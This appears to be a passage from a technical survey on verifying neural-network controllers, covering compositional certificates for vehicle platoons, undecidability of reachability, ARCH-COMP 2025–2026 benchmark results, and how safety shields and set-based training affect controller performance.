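| Microgrid | 50 | timed out | 1,051 seconds |

With shared proofs, verification time hardly depends on the size of the network, because a larger network needs the same few checks as a smaller one.

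Another test attached five vehicles to a verified platoon of five. Reusing the existing controllers and certificates cut verification from 236 seconds to 61. Training took about 27 minutes in both cases, so the total fell by only 12%, from 1,868 seconds to 1,653. The reduction was larger when one drone was added to a formation of three. Verification fell from 505 seconds to 108, and the total from 706 to 360. These figures are averages of three runs and vary a good deal. Full verification of a ten-vehicle platoon averaged 138 seconds in the first test and 236 in the second.

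The theorem limits how far any vehicle can move from its target, but it does not require each vehicle to react less than the one ahead. Zhou and colleagues measured these reactions in simulation by making the speed at the front of the platoon rise and fall. With the larger of two disturbances, the original reinforcement-learning controller amplified the variation in speed by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. A controller trained with Zhang and colleagues' method amplified it by up to 1.12, while the new controller reduced it slightly, with a factor of 0.993.

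### Collisions and delays

String stability does not rule out collisions, because a bounded disturbance can still be large enough to close a small gap. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) therefore also gives each vehicle a barrier function, which limits how fast the vehicle's safety margin may shrink. The limit depends on the vehicle's own margin and those of its neighbours.

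Training and verification for three vehicles took 37 minutes, and the results carried over to 30 and 300 vehicles with no extra work. Starting from scratch took two hours for six vehicles and timed out for 30. The certified controllers' error in tracking the desired speed was about 12% larger than that of the original controllers.

Communication delays make each local proof much larger. If a vehicle may receive information that is up to five steps old, its next move can depend on what its neighbour was doing at any of those steps. For two vehicles with two variables each, the verifier has to consider 24 numbers instead of 4. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) reduces the work by excluding histories that cannot occur from the chosen starting states. It also requires the certificate's value to decrease only when recent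 values in the neighbourhood are not much higher than the subsystem's present value.

Verification with both shared proofs and restricted histories took about 380 seconds for platoons of 10 and of 50 vehicles. With restricted histories alone, it took more than 4,600 seconds for 10 vehicles and timed out for 50. With shared proofs alone, it timed out after five hours in every case, even for the smallest networks. Sharing reduces the number of local proofs, but it does not help if a single proof is too hard.

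### Safe networks that fail the test

The local conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary. According to *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009), this is true of most small-gain results. A stable network can therefore fail to meet the conditions, and strong coupling makes this more likely.

For example, suppose that two subsystems follow

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂ and x₂⁺ = −0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂.

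Each step rotates the joint state and shrinks it by about 6%, so the system always settles at zero. But if each certificate is the distance from zero, |xᵢ|, the gains are 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.3, and the test fails. Multiplying the certificates by different constants does not help, because lowering one total raises the other. Changing the −0.8 to +0.8 leaves the gains the same but makes the system unstable, and its state can grow by 30% at each step. A test based only on the sizes of the gains cannot distinguish the two systems, so it has to reject both. A joint certificate such as x₁² + x₂² would prove the first system stable.

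*Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows how coupling reduces what a divided proof can cover. The paper studies ten connected oscillators with 20 state variables in total, too many for existing solvers to handle with one certificate. Its method separately bounds the worst effect each neighbour can have on an oscillator, then adds up the bounds. The sum can overstate the coupling because these worst effects may never happen together.

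Each certificate approximates Zubov's function for one isolated oscillator. This function reaches 1 at the edge of the oscillator's region of attraction. The best certificates proved stability up to levels between 0.20 and 0.30 in a sparsely connected network, depending on the oscillator, and between 0.14 and 0.21 in a network with more connections. A smaller neural network that had worked in the sparse case could not certify any region in the denser one. Larger neural networks did certify a region for the same oscillators, so the failure came from the certificate rather than from instability. The successful proofs took between 5 and 13 hours.

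### When subsystems differ

Subsystems can share a proof only if their dynamics are identical and, in the work on delays, their delays are too. Real vehicles differ in weight, brakes and tyres. If a platoon mixes five types of vehicle in any order and each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, there are 25 possible pairs to verify. If each also reacts to the one behind, there are 125 combinations of three vehicles.

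Zhang and colleagues allow for differences by proving the conditions for a whole range of parameters, as do Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues require the next state to depend linearly on the parameters and the certificate to be convex, meaning that its value at the midpoint between two states is never more than the average of its values at the two. If the condition holds for parameter values of 1 and 2, it also holds for 1.5, because the next state for 1.5 lies halfway between the other two and the certificate's value there is at most the average of its values at those two. The verifier therefore needs to check only the extreme combinations of parameters. The number of combinations doubles with each independent parameter, reaching 1,024 for ten, and a single certificate has to work for all of them.

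If the subsystems are too different to share anything, each needs its own certificate and proof. The work then grows in proportion to the number of subsystems, provided each has only a few neighbours.

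## What makes verification expensive

Dividing a proof is worthwhile because undivided proofs soon require too much computation. Researchers disagree about the cause, which could be the size of the network, the equations of motion, the number of state variables, the horizon or the specification.

### Checking a network by itself

Deciding whether a ReLU network maps any input in a given set to a bad output is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe both the input set and the set of bad outputs. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, credit this result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues and note that Sälzer and Lange later repaired the proof. Anyone can check a claimed failure by running the network once, but every known method for ruling out failures takes exponential time on some networks.

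The exponential growth comes from the ReLU units. Once a verifier fixes whether each unit passes its input on or outputs zero, linear programming can check the rest quickly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The small network in Prebet and colleagues' car had 32 units, which allow up to 4.3 billion combinations, and 100 units allow up to about 10³⁰.

Most networks are much easier to verify than this worst case, because only the units that switch inside the region being checked matter. If bound propagation shows that 22 of the 32 units never switch, 1,024 combinations remain, and cutting the region into smaller boxes leaves fewer units that switch in each one. The number of units is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a check needs. The amount also depends on the weights, which training can change.

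### Running the network in a loop

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm always gives the right answer in finite time. Safety over an unlimited horizon is undecidable for general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that it is also undecidable for nonlinear dynamics in general, whatever the controller.

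Schilling and Zimmermann proved that a network can make the problem undecidable even when the dynamics only copy the action into the state (xₜ₊₁ = uₜ). In their proof, the network imitates a *two-counter machine*, a primitive computer that stores two whole numbers and follows a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can always predict whether one will stop.

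The state of the loop consists of the current line number and the two counters. A few ReLU units are enough to detect the current line. For whole numbers p and ℓ, the expression

ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

equals 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. Other units then carry out that line's instruction, and the loop feeds the result back in as the next state. The loop reaches the target set exactly when the machine stops, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether the machine stops.

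The network needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the loop has a single starting state. The difficulty comes entirely from the unlimited time horizon, since computing even the next thousand steps is easy.

### What the theorems leave open

The construction depends on noise-free numbers that can grow without limit, unlike the speed of a car. A finite horizon also makes the problem decidable if the dynamics are piecewise linear, because the exact reachable set is then a finite collection of flat-sided shapes. But if every shape splits into ten at each step, a single shape becomes a trillion after 12 steps.

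The theorems rule out a method that works for every loop. Schilling and Zimmermann show that reachability is *semi-decidable* for a class of dynamics that includes some models of adaptive cruise control. This means an algorithm can eventually find any failure, but it may run forever if there is none.

Undecidability also means that some safe loops in the class have no certificate that a computer could check. If every safe loop had one, a program could search for a failure and a certificate at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed. The program would then decide whether any loop in the class is safe, which is impossible. Nothing suggests that safe loops without certificates are common in engineering, and in practice a verifier is far more likely to run out of time than to encounter one.

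### The number of variables

Cutting each state variable's range into ten slices gives 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. A verifier that checked a million boxes per second would take at most a second for two or six variables, but 11.6 days for twelve. If the bounds were still too loose and every slice had to be half as wide, the number of boxes would rise by a factor of 4 with two variables, 64 with six and 4,096 with twelve, and the twelve-variable proof would take about 130 years.

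Branch and bound avoids much of this by splitting the region only where necessary, but a certificate still has to hold throughout a region that extends along every state variable. Reachability analysis can need fewer splits if the chosen set of starting states is narrow along some variables, because the tool may not need to split those variables at all. However, the resulting guarantee covers only the chosen starting states.

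### How errors grow around the loop

In the first section's example, the boxes grew because of rotation. Error also arises when a tool ignores how the action depends on the state. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller chooses u = −0.5x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that bounds x and u separately combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, which never happens, and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true range is about a thousandth of its original width, while the computed range is 58 times its original width.

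Modern tools carry a formula for the state through the loop, so most of these errors cancel, but the rest compound. If the computed set widens by 5% at each decision, it is 2.7 times as wide after 20 decisions, 11 times after 50 and 39 billion times after 500. The number of decisions can therefore matter more than the number of seconds they cover. A controller that stabilises the system offsets some of this growth by pulling neighbouring trajectories together.

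### Specifications that need memory

A verifier can check a requirement such as "never enter this region" by testing each reachable state separately, but a requirement in temporal logic may also depend on what has already happened. The standard method translates the requirement into an *automaton*, a small machine that records progress, and then analyses every combination of a system state and an automaton state.

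A robot that must visit ten rooms in a fixed order needs an automaton with 11 states, one for each number of rooms visited so far, from zero to ten. If it may visit them in any order, the automaton has to record which rooms it has visited, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. Combining this automaton with a system of a million cells gives about a billion pairs of cell and automaton state. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original, which makes formal verification intractable for many variables or long horizons.

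### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on how these factors combine comes from the yearly ARCH competition, which runs every tool on the same 64-core server. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The organisers do not rank the tools, and they acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them. Each team also tunes its own settings.

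CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach compute reachable sets for a network that acts at fixed intervals, but represent those sets differently. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with polynomial approximations of the motion. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as acting continuously, so its proofs apply to a slightly different system.

These are the times in seconds for the benchmarks that no tool showed to be unsafe under fixed-interval control. A dash means that the team reported no result.

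| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.65 | violation | 4.1 |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU network | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
| Same cart, sigmoid network | 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Same cart, tanh output | 4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Simple car model (unicycle) | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
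| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | – | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | – | no proof |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | no proof | 67 | – | 825 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 227, smaller starting set | no proof | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no proof | – | – | no proof |

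The difference in how immrax models the controller affects the result for the single pendulum. The other three tools proved the property, but under continuous control the pendulum does fail to reach its target in time. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in one place and as a proof in another.

In the other benchmarks, the controllers violated their limits, which is much quicker to establish because a single trajectory is enough to prove it. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all showed in under seven seconds that an airplane controller with 12 state variables breaks its limits. They also found that the "more robust" double-pendulum controller breaks its limits, but these were tighter than the limits for the "less robust" one, so the two results don't show which controller is better.

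The remaining benchmark, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The pilot can often respond with any of three accelerations, so ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences. The specification covers all of them, but the tools simplified the problem by assuming that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA and CROWN-Reach tried both rules with four initial climb rates. They found violations in five of the eight cases and proved the other three, but only for the accelerations that the rules select.

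### Why four variables can be harder than twelve

CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds but could not verify the spacecraft, which has four variables and much simpler dynamics. The quadrotor's starting set is favourable because only its position and velocity can vary, while its six angles and rotation rates all start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach split only four of the varying quantities, into 8, 8, 8 and 2 slices, giving 1,024 pieces. Splitting each of the 12 variables into eight slices would have given about 69 billion.

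JuliaReach was not precise enough to complete the proof for this starting set, but it succeeded in about ten seconds on a set 100 times narrower in each of the six varying directions. Covering the original set would take a trillion such proofs, or about 300,000 years of computation at that speed. A modest loss of precision can therefore make a proof practically impossible when several variables are uncertain.

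The cart-pole is hard to verify mainly because of its long horizon. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the ten-second specification covers 500 decisions, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because this high frequency makes the computed sets too loose. The tolerance is also strict, since the cart's position in metres and the pole's angle in radians must both end within 0.001 of zero. CORA succeeded only when the starting range of each variable was cut to 40% of its width. Covering the full set would take 81 pieces of this size, or about five hours if all were equally easy to verify.

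For the spacecraft, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification. The craft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the docking point, and both speed and distance are nonlinear functions of the state variables. The limit is also very tight for some starting states. In the nearest corner of the starting set, 99 metres away, the craft can already be moving at 0.396 metres per second when the limit is 0.403, so an error of 0.008 is enough to cause a false alarm. JuliaReach produced a proof in seven seconds when the starting velocities were halved, which leaves a much wider margin.

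The form of the controller matters too, since Kresse and colleagues verified their lookup-table controllers for the same dynamics on a larger starting set.

### The same task with two controllers

The navigation benchmark isolates the effect of training. A robot must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and end in a goal region. The benchmark compares two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, under the same dynamics, starting set, horizon and specification. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning. The other was trained on whole sets of states, so its training accounted for everything the robot might do from a slightly uncertain position.

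CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one, a 181-fold difference. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller but only 25 for the robust one, which it verified in a sixth of the time. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.

The network therefore accounts for a large part of the verification effort here. Both networks are the same size, so size does not explain the difference. The gain varies greatly between tools, and one pair of controllers on one task cannot show how large it would be elsewhere. Even so, this is good evidence for training with verification in mind, provided the controller still performs well.

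### Little change since 2025

The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025) gives results for the same four tools and a fifth, NNV. Verification times for the two-variable pendulum ranged from 0.6 seconds with CROWN-Reach to 99 seconds with NNV, which split the starting set into 1,400 pieces. The choice of tool therefore greatly affects verification time, even for small problems.

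The set of benchmarks that the four returning tools could solve hardly changed in 2026. JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote part of its code:

| JuliaReach benchmark | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU network | 232 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 40 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Single pendulum | 11 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Simple car model | 16 seconds | 7 seconds |

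Even with the speed-up, it did not prove the quadrotor or spacecraft benchmark. The other tools took about as long as before. CROWN-Reach, for example, took 3,485 seconds on the quadrotor in 2025 and 3,466 in 2026. The only additional proof the previous year was by CORA.

So little progress in two years suggests that the unsolved benchmarks need better methods rather than faster code. But only a few teams take part, and they may have been working on other problems. The competition also doesn't test large networks, since none of its controllers has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. According to Sasaki and colleagues, tools that check networks in isolation can handle some much larger ones, which suggests that the control loop is the harder part to verify.

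### Larger networks, few variables

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on network size. It verifies neural barrier functions for six continuous-time systems with two to four state variables. Four of the systems have no control input, and for these the proof shows that the system stays safe. For the other two, the proof shows that in every state inside the barrier's safe region, some permitted action keeps the safety margin from shrinking too fast. It does not show that any particular controller chooses that action, so an engineer would still need a shield or a verified controller.

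The condition contains the gradient of the barrier network, which is harder to bound than its output. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, and the entries of these matrices vary across the region. The method therefore has to bound products of two uncertain numbers. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, and so

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

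The lower bound on the product ab is linear in a and b. For a and b between 1 and 3, the bound is a + b − 1. At a = b = 2 it gives 3, while the true product is 4. If a₀ and b₀ are the lower limits of a and b, the error is exactly (a − a₀)(b − b₀), so halving both ranges cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. The upper limits give a second bound of the same kind, and the method averages the two.

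Vertovec and colleagues start with a coarse mesh of triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and cut a piece along its longest edge whenever the bounds are inconclusive. They ran everything on a desktop computer with a 6-gigabyte graphics card:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 seconds | 10.6 minutes |
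| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 seconds | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 seconds | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 seconds | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 minutes | not applicable |

The largest network needed fewer regions than two of the smaller ones, but each region took about 16 milliseconds, compared with one millisecond for the network with 25,446 regions. The largest network has about 16 times as many weights as that one, so the time per region here grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, far more slowly than in the exponential worst case. The two networks belong to different systems, so the match may be partly coincidence.

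The last row is almost certainly the cart-pole, the only system with four variables. Its network has the same two layers of 64 neurons as three of the others, but the proof needed between 119 and 2,113 times as many regions. The dynamics differ too, so the extra variables may not explain the whole difference.

These figures bear on the disagreement over whether the obstacle is slow tools or too many variables. The new method was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two systems that both could verify. If every added variable multiplied the number of regions by ten, a 300-fold speedup would allow only two or three more variables. Faster tools have made verification practical for many small systems, but at that rate they could not verify a controller for a robot with 30 joints. That would require a method that avoids dividing the whole state space, for example by exploiting linear dynamics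 or weak coupling between parts.

### Comparing proofs of different kinds

Published scaling figures often give only the number of dimensions. The table below adds what each proof was about, using some of the largest or hardest cases from each line of work:

| Method | Dynamics | State variables | Horizon | What the proof shows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear backup controllers, Xiong and Jagannathan | Linear, with bounded noise | 896, in 32 separate groups of 28 | 1,000 steps | The backup stays safe | 49 minutes |
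| ReachECO, Kresse and colleagues | Linear spacecraft motion | 4 | More than 850 steps | A lookup-table controller obeys a speed limit | 15 to 65 minutes |
| CORA, Sasaki and colleagues | Nonlinear quadrotor | 12 | 5 seconds, 50 decisions | A neural controller reaches and holds a height from one small starting set | 33 seconds |
| CT-BaB, Shi and colleagues | Nonlinear quadrotor | 6 | Unlimited | A neural controller settles at its target | 1.5 hours with training |
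| Zubov-based training, Li and colleagues | Nonlinear cart-pole | 4 | Unlimited | A neural controller brings the system close to its target | 21 hours |
| Smooth networks, Wei and colleagues | Nonlinear robot arm | 8 | Unlimited | A neural controller brings the system close to its target despite small disturbances | 9.5 hours |
| Neural barriers, Vertovec and colleagues | Nonlinear cart-pole | 4 | Unlimited | A safe action always exists | 36 minutes |
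| Networked certificates, Zhou and colleagues | 50 interacting vehicles | 100, in small local proofs | Unlimited | Disturbances stay bounded along the platoon | 18 minutes with training |

The 896 variables in the first row can't be compared directly with the six in CT-BaB's row, because the two methods scale differently with the number of variables. For a linear system, moving the whole reachable set forward by one step takes a matrix multiplication. With 896 variables, that is about 720 million ordinary multiplications, which a modern computer can do in a fraction of a second. Cutting each variable's range into just two slices would produce about 10²⁷⁰ boxes, so no method that divides the state space could have handled this system. CT-BaB has to divide the state space because the bounds for its nonlinear system and neural controller would otherwise be too loose.

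Xiong and Jagannathan never analyse their neural network, because the shield can overrule it, whereas Shi and colleagues prove that the network itself steers the quadrotor to its target. Their proof is also not limited to a fixed time horizon. The 896 variables consist of only 32 independent groups of 28.

A fairer comparison would therefore be between those 28 variables, for a linear backup controller over 1,000 steps, and 12 variables for a neural controller with nonlinear dynamics over 50 decisions, or eight with no time limit. These numbers are much closer, and most of the remaining difference arises because the 28-variable system has linear dynamics and its proof leaves out the network.

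## Whether verifiability costs performance

Training a controller to pass verification is worthwhile only if the controller still does its job. A car that never moves, for example, is easy to prove safe but useless. Supporters of shields and of joint training disagree about how much requiring a proof reduces return. The published results conflict, partly because they measure different things.

### The argument that it must

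A sound verifier accepts only safe controllers, and the safe controllers are only some of all possible controllers. The best member of a smaller set cannot beat the best member of a larger set that contains it, so

best verified return ≤ best safe return ≤ best return of any controller.

This holds for every task and every sound verifier, as long as all three returns use the same reward, model and starting states.

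The total loss in performance has two parts. The first is the gap between the best controller and the best safe one. Every safe controller loses at least this much, whether or not it is verified, but the gap is zero if the reward already punishes violations heavily enough. The second is the gap between the best safe controller and the best one that the verifier accepts, which depends on the verifier. Manganaris and colleagues give a reason to expect this second loss to be large. They suggest that the complexity that makes learned robot controllers capable also limits how much confidence anyone can have in them.

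A verified controller can still outperform an unconstrained one in practice, because training rarely finds the best controller. Suppose that the best possible return is 100, the best safe return is 97 and the best verified return is 94. Ordinary training might stop at 85, and training under the safety constraint at 90. The verified controller would then score 5 points higher, even though the constraints lower the best achievable return.

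A constraint can help performance because the learner wastes no attempts on crashes and has fewer actions to try. Two results are consistent with this: Xiong and Jagannathan's shielded controllers earned more reward than ordinary ones on 19 of 24 benchmarks, and reward rose after Kresse and colleagues repaired their cruise controls. A constraint can also hurt performance, because an unconstrained learner may learn more about the dynamics by taking dangerous actions.

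### What one braking decision costs

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its network outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for one step of 0.1 seconds. The car covers 1.01 metres during the step and ends it at 10.2 metres per second. It then needs 10.2²/10 = 10.40 metres to stop, so accelerating is safe if at least 11.41 metres of road are clear.

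Now suppose that a verifier divides the states into boxes and has to approve or reject an action for a whole box at once. The car's box extends 0.2 metres per second on either side of its speed and 0.5 metres on either side of its position. In the worst corner, the car is travelling at 10.2 metres per second and is half a metre closer to the obstacle. The verifier therefore demands

1.03 + 10.4²/10 + 0.5 = 12.35 metres.

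The verifier requires 12.34 metres of clear road before it allows acceleration. Safety requires 11.41 metres, and over-approximation adds the other 0.93, so the verifier rejects accelerating with 12 metres clear even though it is safe. Making the boxes a tenth as wide in both directions would cut the excess to about 9 centimetres but require 100 times as many boxes.

The calculation is the same if the uncertainty comes from the car's sensors, but then the car needs all 12.35 metres. If the speedometer can be wrong by 0.2 metres per second and the position by half a metre, the car may actually be at the worst combination of speed and position. A better verifier would not shorten this distance, though better sensors would.

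### Four ways to report the same loss

The missing 0.93 metres can show up in an experiment as any of four costs:

- The return falls, because the network learns to hang back and the journey takes longer.
- A shield overrides the network more often, because the network keeps asking to accelerate with 12 metres clear.
- The certified region shrinks, because the verifier gives up on states that are in fact safe.
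- Computation increases, because the verifier uses smaller boxes to recover the distance.

A shield's override rate does not determine how much return is lost. A shield that overrides 5% of actions may hardly affect the return if a slightly different action works just as well, or it may stop a robot from ever getting through a doorway. A network can also reduce its override rate to zero by acting more cautiously, which lowers its return.

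Papers usually report the measure that their method is designed to improve. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains controllers to maximise the volume of the certified region. Li and colleagues mention a quadrotor model that was five times faster to verify after certified training than after counterexample training. Neither a larger region nor a faster proof shows how quickly the quadrotor reaches its target. Marzari and colleagues note that methods rest on different assumptions and cover different time horizons, so even two figures for the same measure may not be comparable.

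### When a shield costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ensuring safety with an ideal shield does not reduce performance. Like the shields for finite models, such a shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable, and passes every other action unchanged.

The proof shows that the best return with the shield equals the best safe return. The system executes only safe actions, whatever the network proposes, so the shielded network cannot achieve a higher return than the best safe controller. It can match that return because the shield never blocks the best safe controller's actions. Oh and colleagues also show that any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this kind converges with the shield in place.

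The second step fails as soon as the shield blocks a safe action. A shield that requires 12.35 metres when 11.41 would be enough rules out any controller that accelerates between those distances, and the best safe controller may be one of those. The theorem therefore implies that overcautious shields are the source of the performance loss, and that designers should make the shield as permissive as possible. It does not provide a way to build such a shield, and Oh and colleagues note that the standard numerical method for computing the largest safe set does not scale beyond six continuous state variables.

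Their experiments used learned approximations instead. In one task, a simulated two-wheeled car had to reach a goal among pillars. In the other, it had to drive as fast as possible around a circle inside a square wall. One shield checked each action by simulation, as Bastani's does, and allowed no violations in five training runs on either task. A second shield used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the unshielded learners had.

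On the goal task, both shielded learners earned about as much reward as unshielded soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. On the circle task, the learner with the simulating shield earned clearly more than unshielded SAC. High rewards on that task require moving fast close to a wall, so many of an unshielded learner's attempts end in collisions.

On the circle task, the unshielded learner's return levelled off below the optimum by the end of training. A controller that imitated the shielded one would have earned more. This is direct evidence for the reply to the subset argument, and it also shows that a baseline can be weak even when its training curve is flat.

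### Replacing, projecting and masking unsafe actions

A shield can replace an unsafe action with any safe one, project it onto the closest safe one, or mask unsafe actions beforehand so the network cannot choose them. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared all three methods on an inverted pendulum and on a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each and added random disturbances. All the shields relied on the same precomputed safe set, so differences in return came from how each shield used the set, not from its size.

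The shielded controllers never broke a limit. On the pendulum, most of them also earned about as much as the unshielded ones. The quadrotor separated the methods more clearly. The table gives average rewards after training for four of the algorithms. Values closer to zero are better, and "replacement" means a random safe action:

| Algorithm | No shield | Violation rate, no shield | Replacement | Overrides | Projection | Overrides |
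|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 94% | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0% | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 95% | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| SAC | −0.88 | 96% | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |

Three of the four unshielded controllers were outside the limits almost all the time. They had not learned to stabilise the quadrotor, so beating them proves little. Discrete PPO is the useful comparison, because its unshielded controller was safe and performed well. Replacement nearly matched that controller, while projection performed much worse. Masking also performed worse, scoring −0.25, although with TD3 it scored −0.16 and beat both replacement and projection.

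Krasowski and colleagues attribute the weakness of projection to its choice of the closest safe action, which usually lies on the edge of the safe range and leaves even fewer safe actions at the next step. If the network proposes several unsafe actions in a row, almost no safe actions may remain.

Continuous PPO shows why the override rate is a poor substitute for the return. Replacement intervened half as often as projection but earned less.

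Performance depended on how training recorded the shield's overrides. The program can store the network's proposed action, the action the shield executed, or the proposed action with a penalty. With discrete PPO and random replacement, storing the proposed action gave −0.13, adding the penalty gave −0.11, and storing the executed action gave −0.42, with overrides on 82% of steps. PPO is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy, and replaced actions don't come from that policy. All three cases had the same task, safe set and guarantee, so the guarantee cannot explain the drop in performance. With the penalty, the shielded controller matched the unshielded one exactly and almost never needed an override.

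### Training on sets of observations

Shields leave the network unverified. When the network itself must pass verification, it can be trained for that, as the robust navigation controller in the previous section was. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) develops this kind of training for controllers whose observations may be wrong by up to ε in each variable.

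Ordinary actor-critic training passes one observation through the network and adjusts the resulting action to raise the critic's estimate of the return, Q. Set-based training passes the whole set of possible observations through the network and obtains a set of actions that contains every possible response. For a single action variable, it then adjusts the network to increase

Q(s, c) − (η/ε) · ln(width of the action set),

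where c is the centre of the action set and η controls the strength of the penalty. Wendl and colleagues set both η and ε to 0.1, so one unit of the logarithm counts as much as one unit of expected return.

Suppose the controller is a = −ks and the observation can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. The set of possible actions then has width 0.2k. Doubling k doubles this width and adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the penalty, so it improves the training objective only if it raises the critic's estimate of the return by at least 0.69. The trained controller therefore responds less to observation errors, but also less to real deviations.

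The penalty can also tighten the bounds without reducing performance. In the earlier example of certified training, two large weights cancelled each other out, and shrinking them made the proof easier without changing the function. Shrinking k, by contrast, changes the controller's behaviour. The two effects cannot be distinguished by the width of the action set, so the penalty encourages both.

Wendl and colleagues judged the controllers by a guaranteed return, which counts the worst reward in the computed reachable set at every step. If the quadrotor should be at height zero and the reachable heights run from 0.1 to 0.5 metres, the step counts as −0.5, even if the quadrotor is actually at 0.3. This measure combines performance and provability in one number, but it also lowers the controller's score for any looseness in the verifier's bounds.

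By this measure, the set-based controllers tolerated observation errors up to nine times larger than the other controllers. Adversarial training, which exposes the network to individual perturbations chosen to be harmful, protected it against the kind of attack used in training, but the guaranteed return was no better than with ordinary training.

Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that their most robust controllers can perform worse than ordinary ones when observation errors are small or absent. In a one-dimensional task, for example, their quadrotor climbed more slowly and reached its target later. Raising η lowered the guaranteed return slightly when there was no noise and increased it when the noise was large. A variant that also passes sets through the critic recovered the lost performance at small errors and kept much of the robustness.

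Part of this loss in performance comes from appropriate caution rather than a flaw in the method. A controller that might receive wrong observations, like the car with the inaccurate speedometer, should react more cautiously than one that never does. If the sensors are accurate, that caution is unnecessary.

Training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long on the three small tasks, and four to five times as long when the sets also passed through the critic. On the navigation task, the simpler version added roughly 400 seconds over 2,000 episodes, about as much time as it saved in a single proof with CORA. On Hopper, training took 7.7 times as long, and no existing tool could verify the result.

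*BernBRS* (2026) describes a similar penalty for PPO on a network with 17 inputs. The method gradually increases the assumed error and the weight of the penalty between 10% and 60% of the way through training, so the network can begin learning the task first. The finished controller had an average return of 4,339 over ten runs. To know how much the penalty reduced the return, one would have to compare this figure with the return of the same network trained without it.

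### Return and proof on the same tasks

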